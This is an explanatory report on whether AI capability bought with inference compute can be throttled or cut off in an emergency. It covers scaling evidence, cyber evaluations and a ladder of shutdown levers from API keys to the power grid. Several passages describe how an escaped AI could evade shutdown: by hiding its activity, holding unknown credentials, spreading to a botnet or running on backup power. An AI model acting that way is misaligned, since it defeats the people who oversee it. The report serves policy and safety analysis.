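# Whether AI capability bought with serving-time compute can be withdrawn in a crisis

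## What is serving-time capability, and why might it be easier to withdraw than weights?

Serving-time compute, often called inference compute in the literature, is the computing power used to run a trained AI model rather than to train it. Developers can make a system more capable with either kind of compute, and they have relied increasingly on serving-time compute since the first "reasoning" models appeared in late 2024. A current system's serving-time capability is therefore the part of what it can do that depends on how much compute it gets for the task at hand.

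A trained model is a file, and nobody can recall it once copies have spread. Serving-time compute comes from running machines, which whoever runs them can turn down or off. Capability that depends on this compute may therefore be safer to permit, because a government or a company could withdraw it in an emergency, but this depends on how developers train and run these systems.

### From training to a running model

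A language model is a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. In pretraining, the first and usually largest stage, software gives the model a stretch of text, compares its prediction of the next word with the actual word, and adjusts the weights to make the actual word slightly more likely. It repeats this over trillions of words. Post-training then shapes how the model reasons and behaves. One of its main methods is reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights to favour attempts that scored well. The developer ends up with a file of weights that costs almost nothing to copy. If the developer publishes the file, the model is called an open-weight model.

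To run a model, an operator has to load the weights file onto chips, usually in a data centre. The chips then compute through the weights once for every token (a word or piece of a word) that the model produces. Longer outputs take more compute, as does running more copies at the same time. Most users never hold the weights. They send requests to a company that hosts the model and get text back.

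The simplest way to use more compute on a task is to let the model write for longer before it answers. This intermediate text is called the reasoning trace. Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that pretraining is like sending an employee through school and university, while serving-time compute is like giving that employee 1,000 minutes for a report instead of ten. By Ord's account, a preview version of OpenAI's o3 model wrote as much text as the Encyclopaedia Britannica to solve a puzzle that a person would do for less than five dollars.

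An operator can also run the model many times on the same problem and keep the best attempt, which works well only if there is a way to tell good attempts from bad ones. In search, the software calls the model at each step to judge which continuations look promising and explores those more deeply, as DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero did with moves in Go. Several copies of a model can also work as a team of agents, using tools and dividing up the tasks.

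Agents are a harder case, because their ability comes partly from the software around the model. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), distinguishes "inference gain", which comes from more compute, from "systems gain", which comes from tools and orchestration. Its example of systems gain is Big Sleep, a Google DeepMind system that joined a language model to a code browser and a debugger and became the first such agent to find a previously unknown software vulnerability. Once people know how to build such a system, that knowledge spreads freely, and cutting off compute would not remove it.

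Some of the ability to use serving-time compute is also stored in the weights. Ord told 80,000 Hours that developers can't simply increase the amount of compute a model uses. A model needs a good deal of reinforcement learning before it can produce reasoning traces ten times as long and stay coherent.

### Ord's distinction, and what it does to the value of weights

*Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025), a GovAI technical report published in October, distinguishes two uses of inference compute. In inference-at-deployment, the operator uses it to answer a request. The benefit is limited to that answer, and the next one needs as much compute again. In inference-during-training, the developer uses it to produce good answers and then trains a model on them, so the benefit stays in the weights. The chips may do identical work in both cases. Ord compares the difference between scaling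 up pretraining and scaling up inference to that between a stock and a flow, and inference-during-training is a way to turn the flow back into stock.

How much can the flow add? An earlier essay by Ord, Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), gives a rule of thumb in orders of magnitude (factors of ten):

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pretraining + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

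If a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP (arithmetic operations) is given 10,000 times as much serving-time compute, the exponent becomes 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8, so the model performs roughly like one trained with 10²⁷ FLOP. Under this rule, removing the extra compute returns the user to the 10²⁴ level. Ord warns against relying too heavily on the formula. The gain varies by task, and many techniques reach a plateau beyond which more compute does nothing.

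Ord argues from this that weights become less valuable. Suppose frontier training levels off at about the level of GPT-5, while the compute spent at deployment grows a hundredfold. A thief who steals the weights avoids the cost of training but still has to pay to run the model, which costs more than training for any large-scale use. Someone who downloads published weights must also "bring your own compute", as he put it to 80,000 Hours. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, added that a company that releases its weights gives away nearly everything if 99% of the compute goes into training, but very little if only 1% does.

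Ord has become more cautious about this argument. In the Forethought essay of February 2025, he wrote that rapid serving-time scaling lowers the importance of open weights and of securing closed ones. In the October report he wrote that it "somewhat" lowers both, and in the interview he called the argument his hypothesis. He also makes an exception for people who need only a few answers, such as the information required to obtain a chemical or biological weapon. Serving-time scaling helps them because they don't face a large running bill, and more of the models in circulation can reach the necessary level if someone spends heavily on a handful of queries.

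The weights may also become easier to steal. *Scaling inference*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that a system that relies on serving-time compute may have fewer weights than an equally good system built by pretraining alone. One proposed defence against theft is to limit how much data can leave the data centre, and a smaller file would need a tighter limit.

### The recall claim

The arguments so far concern what weights are worth. The further claim, that somebody could withdraw the capability in an emergency, is an inference from arguments like Ord's, not something he asserts. Few writers come close to asserting it. The closest is Ansari (2026), whose *Beyond Training* catalogues twenty mechanisms for governing AI at the point of use. One is "capability throttling", which works through rate limits. By changing a customer's quota, a provider changes how much inference the customer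 can deploy, without needing new infrastructure. Another is an off-switch, with which the provider suspends or revokes a running deployment. Ansari offers both as tools for regulators, not as a reason to let serving-time compute grow.

Anthropic withdrew its model Fable 5 from all users in June 2026 after a US government directive. *Build for the Off Switch*, a commentary published the same week outside the research literature, drew the bluntest conclusion, that "rented frontier capability is revocable". It presented this as a warning to businesses that depend on such models, but under the recall claim the same fact is reassuring.

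A cutoff, in what follows, means stopping a model's service altogether for some or all users, and throttling means reducing the compute per task, per user or in total while the service continues. Set out as an argument, the claim needs four premises:

1. The capability depends on continued compute.
2. Someone who wants to withdraw the capability controls that compute.
3. They can act in time.
4. Nothing equivalent survives the cutoff.

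If all of these hold, the capability can be withdrawn, and permitting it is less risky than permitting the same capability in the form of weights.

When a company shuts off a hosted model, its customers lose everything the model could do, including whatever came from pretraining. This withdrawal is possible because the company hosts the model, and it would work just as well for a model that answered instantly with no reasoning. Serving-time and pretrained capability differ in how easily they can be withdrawn only when the host throttles the model instead of shutting it off, or when somebody else has the weights. A rival with a stolen copy needs only enough compute to run the model normally to keep the pretrained ability, but needs a great deal more to keep the serving-time ability.

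Even then, dependence on compute is a matter of degree. Goemans and colleagues discuss the objection that the base model still limits what extra compute or clever orchestration can achieve, and that many well-known demonstrations used models at or near the frontier. To the extent that this is right, throttling compute still leaves a strong model available.

There are reasonable arguments on both sides about whether authorities could control serving-time compute. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) suggests that heavy inference demands may push users into cloud data centres, where know-your-customer rules (checks on who is renting) could give authorities some leverage. But operators can spread serving across many sites far more easily than they can spread training. *The Chip, Not the Code*, a commentary on export controls, argues that running open-weight models in a decentralised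 way already works and "genuinely defeats the ability to switch off access".

Regulators have to notice a problem before they can act in time. Ord told 80,000 Hours that one user who gets a million times the normal compute consumes only as much as a million ordinary users, so regulators who look at total consumption might see nothing odd.

The hardest premise to secure may be that no equivalent capability survives a cutoff. Residual capability is whatever a user can still do afterward with the weights, outputs and hardware that remain. It can come from stockpiled outputs, such as code or designs the system produced earlier, from distilled models, which are trained on another model's outputs to reproduce its performance with less compute, or from substitutes. Goemans and colleagues cite two substitutes: an open-weight Qwen model with only four billion weights that matched OpenAI's o3-mini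 at its high setting once researchers applied a new inference-scaling technique, and DeepSeek-V3.2, which beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times more tokens. The dependence on serving-time compute that makes one system's capability withdrawable also lets a weaker system catch up, provided its user has chips.

### Why a cap on pretraining raises the stakes

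A pretraining-only cap is an agreement that limits compute for pretraining but not for post-training or serving. No such treaty exists, though regulation already tends to focus on training compute. The EU AI Act presumes systemic risk in models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and a US executive order, since revoked, required reports above 10²⁶. These thresholds trigger duties rather than limit compute, and Ansari finds that neither attaches an obligation to inference. (The EU's code of practice does ask developers of the most advanced models to take inference compute into account, as Ord notes.) Legislators have a good reason to prefer training thresholds. In the Forethought essay's terms, these regulate dangerous objects, whereas a limit on serving would have to regulate dangerous uses of objects, which is harder to write into law and enforce.

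A treaty that capped only pretraining would create the plateau that Ord supposes, and the parties would keep competing on whatever it left uncapped. If serving-time capability can be withdrawn, that looks like a decent arrangement, since everyone has the extra capability in normal times and can fall back towards the level of the cap when something goes wrong. If it cannot be withdrawn, the cap slows one route to lasting capability and leaves another open. Ord's deployment scenario also assumes that the gains from post-training stay small compared with those from deployment, which the treaty would not ensure. A developer could use its uncapped serving-time compute to generate training data, then train on that data to keep the gains in its weights.

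### Three kinds of crisis

The premises fare differently depending on what has gone wrong.

Recall is easiest when someone misuses a hosted model, as when a customer uses a company's system to prepare a cyberattack, because the company controls the service and can throttle or suspend the account. Ansari rates thirteen of the twenty mechanisms adequate against a user with few resources, six against a moderately capable one and three against a highly capable one such as an intelligence service. But the company may act too late if the attacker needed only one answer, and the attacker may switch to an open-weight model. *The Wrong Lever*, another commentary on the June 2026 events, makes the second point, saying that an off-switch works only on what obeys it.

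If an AI system is acting outside its operator's control, how easily it can be shut down depends on whose compute it is using. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, consider shutdown relatively straightforward, technically, if the system is confined to data centres. If it has spread to personal computers or a botnet (a network of hijacked machines), they are unsure that shutdown is feasible at all, and they suggest researching measures such as cutting parts of the electrical grid. For as long as the system needed a lot of serving-time compute to run, an escaped copy on scattered hardware would be limited even if no one could switch it off. Wiblin remarked in the 80,000 Hours interview that the first superhuman systems might need so much compute that the world could not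 run enough copies for a takeover.

A state that breaks an agreement usually controls the data centres and has the weights, so it can ignore requests to reduce service. Ansari finds that seventeen of the twenty mechanisms are inadequate against a deployer with the resources of a state, and that the other three, which include rate limits, offer only partial protection. Other governments would have to act on the compute from outside. One plan that Barnett and colleagues review relies on threats of sabotage and export controls on chips to do this. Withdrawal would be easier if the violator rented its compute from another party to the agreement, because that party could switch it off.

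## How much capability is lost when serving-time compute is cut?

The recall claim holds only if a system's capability depends on continued compute. The most direct test is to run the same weights at several compute budgets and compare the results. Researchers did this repeatedly in 2026 and found large losses on some kinds of task and almost none on others.

### A rule of thumb for the loss

Over the range where extra compute helps, a common approximation is

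score = a + b × log₁₀(compute)

Here compute is measured in multiples of a baseline budget, a is the score at that baseline, and b is the number of points that each tenfold increase adds. As an invented example, suppose a model scores 40% at the baseline and b is 12. With 100 times the baseline budget, it scores 64%. A tenfold cut from there lowers the score by b, to 52%, and a hundredfold cut lowers it by 2b, to 40%. The remaining 40% is a, which can't be removed by cutting compute to the baseline. Because the score depends on the logarithm of compute, halving the compute would lower this model's score by fewer than four points.

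Some of the clearest support for the formula comes from cybersecurity. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, and the security company Irregular gave models 10 to 50 times the usual token budgets. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that each doubling of the tokens per attempt added about the same number of points to the success rate. AISI gives an illustrative example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. These figures put b at about 18, so a tenfold cut from 50 million tokens would leave a success rate of about 12%. A hundredfold cut would take the formula below zero, so the real curve must flatten before then. On hard tasks like these, a can be close to zero, and a deep cut then removes nearly all of the capability.

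The curve also flattens at the top. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, which plots the same model at different reasoning levels, notes that scores typically level off as thinking time increases. In a note on metrics of model ability, METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, similarly assumes that agents' scores flatten sooner than humans' as spending rises, and considers this accurate for most tasks today. An operator can take a lot of compute away from a model that is already on the flat part of the curve before anyone notices a difference.

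### The same models at different budgets

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), most of them at AISI, made the broadest comparison in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks. Each model made ten attempts at each task, five of them with feedback on whether its answers were correct. It could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, and when its working memory filled up, it replaced earlier work with a summary and continued.

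The researchers then compared the budget that published evaluations typically allow with their larger one. The last column below converts their average gains into an approximate value of b, in points per tenfold increase in tokens.

| Benchmark | Budgets compared | Gain in points | Approximate b |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1M to 10M tokens | 11.7 | 12 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3M to 10M | 1.3 | 9 |
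| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 to 5M | 11.9 | 6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16M to 30M | 0.3 | 1 |
| HealthBench (clinical reasoning) | 16,000 to 10M | 0.3 | 0.1 |

On HealthBench, a host could cut the budget by a factor of more than 600 and lose a third of a point. A tenfold cut would barely change that score but would lower the FrontierMath score by about 12 points, though that estimate comes from only 12 problems and has a margin of ±11. McFadyen and colleagues consider a curve level when it gains less than one point per tenfold increase in budget at the top of the tested range. By that standard, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench, where the gain looks small only because the two budgets are close together.

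The capability lost also depends on how large the token budget was before the cut. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance by about 25% on the two software benchmarks. Trimming the last few million tokens from a software task therefore loses little capability, but a tenfold cut loses a good deal. AISI suggests that compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit. Ord also expects the largest gains on tasks with verifiable answers and on those that take people a long time. A throttle would therefore hinder cyberattacks more than it would hinder someone who wants expert knowledge explained, if compute affects questions about dangerous knowledge the way it affects the medical questions in HealthBench. None of these tests measures whether it does.

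The method probably overstates what some real users would lose. The researchers credited a model with its best submission, even when it later submitted a different answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, the larger budget raised scores by 15.5 points with feedback but only 8.3 without, and people doing new work rarely have an answer key. The curves also show what a long run had achieved by each point, so they measure the loss from interrupting a run. A user who knew in advance that tokens were limited might plan for the limit and lose less.

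McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models scored higher at large compute budgets and also began to succeed at smaller ones. As models improve, cutting compute lowers their scores by more points but leaves them more capable than earlier models under the same limit.

### Long tasks go first

Average scores don't show which tasks a model can no longer do when compute is cut. AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs rises roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions, and a week of work billions. A token limit therefore in effect limits how long a task the agent can complete.

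AISI measures this with a time horizon, which is how long a human would need for the cyber tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. Cutting the budget from 50 million to 2.5 million tokens shortened one recent model's horizon from about four hours to 40 minutes. The same twentyfold cut reduced the estimated horizon for the strongest models from roughly 14 hours to two, so the horizon shrank by a factor of six or seven in both cases.

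Individual results fit this less well. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, Anthropic's Mythos Preview solved the suite's six tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt under a limit of only 2.5 million tokens. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time under that limit, and the sixth every time without it. Six tasks are a small sample, but on this suite the limit barely reduced the best models' performance.

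Those models need large token budgets for longer operations. AISI built a simulated attack on a corporate network, The Last Ones, with 32 steps from reconnaissance to full takeover. It estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, models had up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, while Claude Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16. A later version of Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten attempts.

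No model that AISI tested finished with a budget below 30 million tokens. A throttle set under that level would have prevented every complete takeover in these tests. It would not have prevented the early steps. The Decoder, describing AISI's chart of progress against tokens, notes that older models flatten out early while the newest climb steeply past 1 million, so a throttled model could still get some way into a network and leave a human attacker to finish. (The simulated network had no active defenders, which makes all of these figures optimistic about real attacks.)

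AISI expected scores to keep rising beyond 100 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues used the later version of Mythos Preview and found that its average progress levelled off within the tested range, just short of full completion. Even on this task, a host that started with a very large token budget might have to cut it deeply before the model lost much capability.

### Lower effort is not always less compute

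Many providers let users choose a reasoning effort, which sets how much the model thinks before it acts. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a reason to doubt that this setting could serve as a throttle on capability. In September 2026, the ARC Prize foundation tested GPT-6 Astra at six effort levels on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions.

It also used two harnesses, programs that connect a model to the games. With the Standard harness, Astra carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The costs are for the whole test, rounded to the nearest $100.

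| Effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

With the Standard harness, lowering the effort setting from maximum to low reduced Astra's score by 45 points. On both harnesses, every lower setting cost more to run than the maximum, probably because a model that thinks less at each turn needs more turns or wastes more of them. So a host that lowered the effort setting in a crisis might make the service worse without freeing any chips. To be sure of reducing compute, it would have to limit total tokens or spending.

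The effort setting barely mattered with the Provider Adapter harness. Astra scored 96.7% with no extra reasoning, far above its best result on the Standard harness. The gain came from how the software preserved earlier work, and the Provider Adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens across the games that both harnesses solved. A host could switch off a feature like that too, because the hidden reasoning stays with the host. But a customer with the weights could keep it running, and a compute limit aimed at long reasoning would not remove it.

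### What extra compute cannot replace

These results refine earlier findings. According to Ord, the research organisation Epoch AI estimated in 2023 that ten times more serving-time compute could improve performance as much as three to ten times more pretraining. When OpenAI announced its o1 model in September 2024, it published a chart showing that scores on a hard mathematics benchmark rose with serving-time compute. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* recorded that OpenAI's next model, o3-preview, cost $27 per puzzle in low-compute mode. ARC Prize stressed at the time that spending more compute on GPT-4 would not have produced the same result.

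*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) tested this trade-off on more recent models. To reach 70% on GPQA-diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the best models in one band of training compute needed about 111,000 tokens, while models with a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million. The paper describes the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, but its token counts differ by a factor of about 14, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude. Both figures agree with Epoch's range.

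He also found that models with more training compute scored higher at every token budget, and that performance levelled off in every period he examined. He takes this as some evidence against Ord's worry that serving-time compute could make a 10²⁴ FLOP model perform like a 10²⁷ FLOP one. If he is right, a pretraining cap would limit capability more than Ord's formula suggests, and there would be less serving-time capability to withdraw. But his curves average the top performers among different models, so they are weaker evidence about a cutoff than tests that hold the weights fixed.

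### Worse answers, fewer tasks, or no service

When compute is short, users can get lower quality per task, have fewer tasks served at once, or lose access entirely. The curves above measure only the loss of quality.

An operator's total compute is the number of tasks running multiplied by the compute each one gets. If a government orders a 99% reduction, the operator can keep every task running on 1% of its previous compute, which lowers performance by about 2b points, or run 1% of the tasks at full quality. Ord points out that if a developer reaches some level of performance by using 100 times more compute per task, its chips can run only 1% as many copies as they could of an equally capable pretrained model. He notes that this can also be seen as the same number of copies working 100 times more slowly.

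Losing 99% of AI workers would severely harm an economy, an army or a research programme that relies on large numbers of them, but it may matter very little to one attacker. Ord cites an estimate by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that the chips used to train a frontier model can run millions of copies of it. One percent of a million copies is 10,000, and an attacker who wants ten hard problems solved needs only ten of them, perhaps after a wait or at a higher price.

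AISI's cyber runs, limited to 50 million tokens each, cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. A hundred attempts would cost around $1,000 at the average price, or $10,000 if scarcity made compute ten times more expensive. Many criminal groups and any state could pay that. Users with longer projects would be easier to constrain because they need more compute. One recent model used up to a billion tokens on MirrorCode, an Epoch AI benchmark in which models rebuild existing software from scratch. But even a billion tokens is a tiny share of what a large provider serves.

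A throttle on total volume therefore does little to stop people with few, valuable tasks, including the would-be weapon makers for whom Ord makes an exception. To restrict them, the operator has to limit the compute per task, which they can also try to get around, for example by making many short attempts in parallel. McFadyen and colleagues found this most effective on self-contained questions and least effective on tasks that build on a persistent environment, such as hacking a network. For those tasks, a user might carry a summary of the work from one session to the next, much as the researchers' own setup did when a model ran out of memory. A limit that counted tokens only within each session would not prevent this.

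Cutting off access avoids these problems because it removes the model along with everything that extra compute added. It also takes the service away from everyone it applies to, including hospitals and people defending their networks.

### When a weaker model gets more compute

Users can turn to another model, whatever the host takes away. Goemans and colleagues cite two substitutes, the small Qwen model and DeepSeek-V3.2, which both used extra serving-time compute to make up for a gap in training. The Qwen model did so through recursive self-aggregation, in which a model repeatedly combines its own draft answers into better ones. Caparelli Piochi writes in a conference poster, *The Inference Gap*, that small models with extended reasoning can outperform models fourteen times larger running at standard settings.

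These cases compare models with different weights, so they don't show how much capability a model loses when it is throttled, but they do show what remains available. The invented model from earlier scores 64% at full budget, and an open-weight rival might score 54% at the same budget. If the host throttles its model tenfold, the score falls to 52%, and a user with enough chips does better with the rival. Throttling the model further would not reduce that user's capability any more, because they can still use the better of the throttled service and what they can run themselves.

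AISI's cyber results allow a rough estimate of where that point lies. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them. AISI had estimated that cyber time horizons double every 4.7 months, so that lag means the open-weight models can complete tasks two to three times shorter than the strongest closed models can. Cutting the strongest models' budget from 50 million to 2.5 million tokens made the tasks they could complete about seven times shorter. On these figures, an attacker facing that cut would do better to switch to an open-weight model and run it at full budget.

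The estimate could be wrong in either direction. The newest closed models have outpaced the 4.7-month trend, and AISI found progress about 60% faster when it measured at 50 million tokens, so the real gap may be wider. How much extra compute helps a weaker model also depends on the task. Ruiloba Portilla compared two open-weight OpenAI models and found that on SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark, the larger model gained about five times as much per additional token as the smaller one. On tau2-bench, the smaller model gained more. He suggests that larger models make better use of extra tokens on harder benchmarks, where a user trying to replace a frontier system would most need the help.

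Goemans and colleagues accept that frontier models may keep the highest peak capability. They worry that more people will be able to do dangerous things as more capability becomes easily accessible. Many of those people won't need a frontier model. Ruiloba Portilla calculates that the cost of running a standard set of benchmarks at a given score falls by a median factor of 73 a year.

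## By what means can serving-time compute be cut off, and how fast?

A capability can be withdrawn in a crisis only if someone can stop the compute behind it in time. Several parties usually share control of that compute. The company that hosts the model decides which requests reach it. A cloud provider may own the machines, another company may run the building, and a utility supplies the power. Each can stop the computing at a different point, and stopping it further from the model tends to shut down more unrelated services.

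| Lever | Who holds it | Time needed after the decision | What else stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revoke an account | Model host | Seconds to minutes | The customer's legitimate work |
| Lower compute budgets | Model host | Minutes | Nothing, but harmless tasks get worse too |
| Withdraw the model from the API | Model host | Minutes to hours | Every product built on the model |
| Suspend a cloud customer | Cloud provider | Minutes to hours | The customer's other software |
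| Let a chip licence lapse | Licence issuer | Up to the full licence term | Everything else on those chips |
| Shut the facility | Data centre operator | Minutes to hours | Every other tenant's machines |
| Cut the network | Operator or network companies | Minutes if the operator agrees, possibly days if not | Every other tenant's traffic |
| Cut grid power | Utility or grid operator | Minutes to disconnect, then hours or days until backup power runs out | Eventually, the whole site |

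The times are rough estimates based on how each cutoff method works. They leave out the time needed to notice the problem, agree on a response and, if the holder refuses, get a court order. Those steps could easily take longer than the cutoff itself.

### Stopping the requests

Customers' software sends requests to a hosted model through an API (application programming interface), and each request carries a key that identifies the customer. The host's software checks the key and the remaining quota before it passes the request to a server. If the host revokes the key, the next request fails. This quickly stops even an agent in the middle of a week-long task, because the agent has to call the model again at every step. The host can also lower the customer's quota, which the same check enforces.

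Both methods act on accounts, so the host has to know which accounts to target. A banned customer can also come back under another name or with someone else's key. Withdrawing the model from the API avoids these problems by refusing everyone, but it is much more disruptive. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* quotes Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio, who warns that workflows built on a model "could be disrupted overnight".

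Even a full withdrawal stops only the copies that the host controls. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, describes a hypothetical copy outside that control. A developer licenses its closed weights to a mid-sized firm, which trains the model further into an agent for commercial cyber operations and runs it on leased capacity in a shared data centre. The licence governs what the firm may build and sell, but it gives the developer no way to operate or stop the agent, so the agent would keep running even if the developer closed its API.

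The firm itself could stop the agent if it noticed a problem and had a way to shut the agent down, but many firms apparently lack a tested way to do so. In a Kiteworks survey of 459 security and compliance professionals, 79% reported no tested means of shutting down an active agent in real time, according to ITPro. Kiteworks sells data-security products, so it has a commercial interest in that finding.

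### Suspending the cloud customer

A cloud provider can cut off some private deployments that the model's developer can't. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposed that governments use cloud providers as enforcers, much as they use airlines to check passengers and banks to block illicit payments. Providers would restrict compute for customers who break the rules and disable systems that behave uncontrollably.

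The provider knows how much hardware a customer rents and has basic technical data on how the customer uses it. Heim and colleagues think this is probably enough to tell large-scale training from inference and to measure the compute consumed. Checking finer details, such as which data a customer trains on, would require access to the customer's code and data. A provider could therefore find an unusually heavy user of inference but would struggle to tell a cyberattack from a drug-discovery project. Unless somebody tells the provider what the customer is running, its simplest option is to suspend the whole account, including any websites and databases the customer runs there.

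Cloud providers add less control over frontier AI than they seem to. Some leading AI firms run their own data centres or have exclusive partnerships with the largest cloud companies, so there may be no independent provider to overrule the developer. Smaller customers can move to a provider in a country with looser rules, which is why Heim and colleagues consider it essential that many countries adopt such rules.

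### Off-switches in chips

An off-switch built into the chip would work wherever the chip was, whether or not the operator cooperated. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) describes several designs. The most relevant is offline licensing, in which a chip works only while it holds a valid licence, and the issuer can decline to renew the licence. The paper also lists caps on the number of operations, "fixed sets" that limit which chips can connect to one another, and model locking, which would restrict what the hardware can deploy.

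All of these mechanisms are best treated as proposals that have not been deployed. In September 2025, Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledged that not all the mechanisms they reviewed were ready for use, particularly those that require changes to hardware. Even if a manufacturer has finished such a mechanism since then, chips already in service would keep running without it until the manufacturer added it to them.

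Most of the designs also suit training better than serving, because they are meant to prevent very large training runs. Restricting each chip to networking with a fixed set of others might stop an operator from joining 50,000 chips into one training cluster, but it would not stop a model that runs on eight. Licensing could stop either use, though not necessarily quickly. If licences last 30 days, a chip whose licence was renewed the day before a crisis could run for another 29 days. Daily licences would make the cutoff faster, but a short failure of the licensing system could then stop every lawful user's chips.

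### The Brown ladder

Colgan and colleagues arrange the options against an AI system that has escaped its operator's control as a ladder with six rungs. For each one they name who would act and why it might fail:

1. **Detection and monitoring**, by the developer or the company deploying the system. The system may conceal its activity, or nobody may be watching closely enough.
2. **Voluntary network disconnection or revocation of credentials**, by the developer or cloud provider. The system may hold credentials that no human knows about.
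3. **Shutdown of the model**, by the developer. Copies may already be running on infrastructure that the developer doesn't control.
4. **Shutdown of the facility**, by the data centre operator. The operator may be unwilling, unreachable or compromised.
5. **Compelled network disconnection**, by the companies that carry the site's traffic. They have to block every path, and the legal authority to make them do it is ill-suited, untested or both.
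6. **Disconnection from the electrical grid**, by a utility, grid operator or government. Backup power may keep the site running, or the system may use compute outside US jurisdiction.

Network disconnection appears at both rung 2 and rung 5. A cooperative operator can disconnect its own machines in minutes. If the operator doesn't cooperate, the authorities have to reach every transit provider and internet exchange that serves the site, and a single missed connection can keep the model connected to the outside. Disconnection cuts off remote customers, but the chips can keep running and people inside the building can still use the model, which matters if the operator is a state breaking an agreement.

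Shutting a facility stops its chips, including those used by other tenants if the building is shared, but it may not stop the service. Large hosts usually run a model at several sites and send each request to one with spare capacity, so closing one site throttles the service by leaving fewer machines for the same users. To cut it off completely, the authorities would have to shut every site. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) makes the same point about powerful systems in general, that there is "no single plug to pull".

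The white paper mainly concerns the sixth rung. Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut an AI system's power fast enough today. They consider a moderately dangerous system that no developer can shut down, running on hardware that the authorities can identify, rather than a civilisational emergency in which officials might ignore the legal obstacles. If the companies involved don't act voluntarily, the realistic route is through the courts, with the grid as "at best a weak backstop".

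The five identified failure modes for a shutdown order include the difficulty of physically locating the system, on-site backup power, and legal and institutional uncertainties. According to Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026), US grid rules don't cover an urgent need to disconnect an industrial facility, and a court order might come too late.

This finding concerns only legal authority and preparation in the United States. Utilities do have equipment that can disconnect a building. But Colgan and colleagues also criticise current policy proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how anyone would carry out the decision. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would make developers throttle, suspend or shut down dangerous systems, which would help at rung 3 but not at rung 6.

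### What happens when the grid connection goes

Data centres have batteries that take over at once and generators that take over soon afterwards, so that computing continues through a power failure. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. PJM, which operates the grid in 13 eastern states and Washington, DC, has recorded three large transfers to backup power in Northern Virginia, in July 2024, February 2025 and July 2026.

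The first incident began with a fault on a 230-kilovolt transmission line. About 1,500 megawatts of demand then disappeared at once, surprising the grid's operators. The American Public Power Association, summarising a review by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), calls the loss "customer-initiated" because the customers' equipment had reacted to the disturbance. Sixty sites ran on generators for hours, according to ServerNews' *Сбой в «Аллее дата-центров» привёл к мгновенному отключению 3 ГВт мощностей* (2026). Savalia's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* (2026) reports that about 1,260 megawatts stayed off the grid until staff reconnected the sites by hand.

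The event of 22 July 2026 was larger and shorter. Equipment failed on a high-voltage line near Ashburn, which has the world's densest concentration of data centres. *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements after 3.8 GW of load* (Howland, 2026) puts the lost demand at 3.8 gigawatts, while earlier accounts put it at just over three. The local utility, Dominion Energy, denied having disconnected anyone and attributed the transfer to the data centres' own control systems, according to The Energy News Beat's *Data Center Alley Crisis Averted, But Sends A Huge Warning*. A PJM official complained that the sites were "disconnecting too early".

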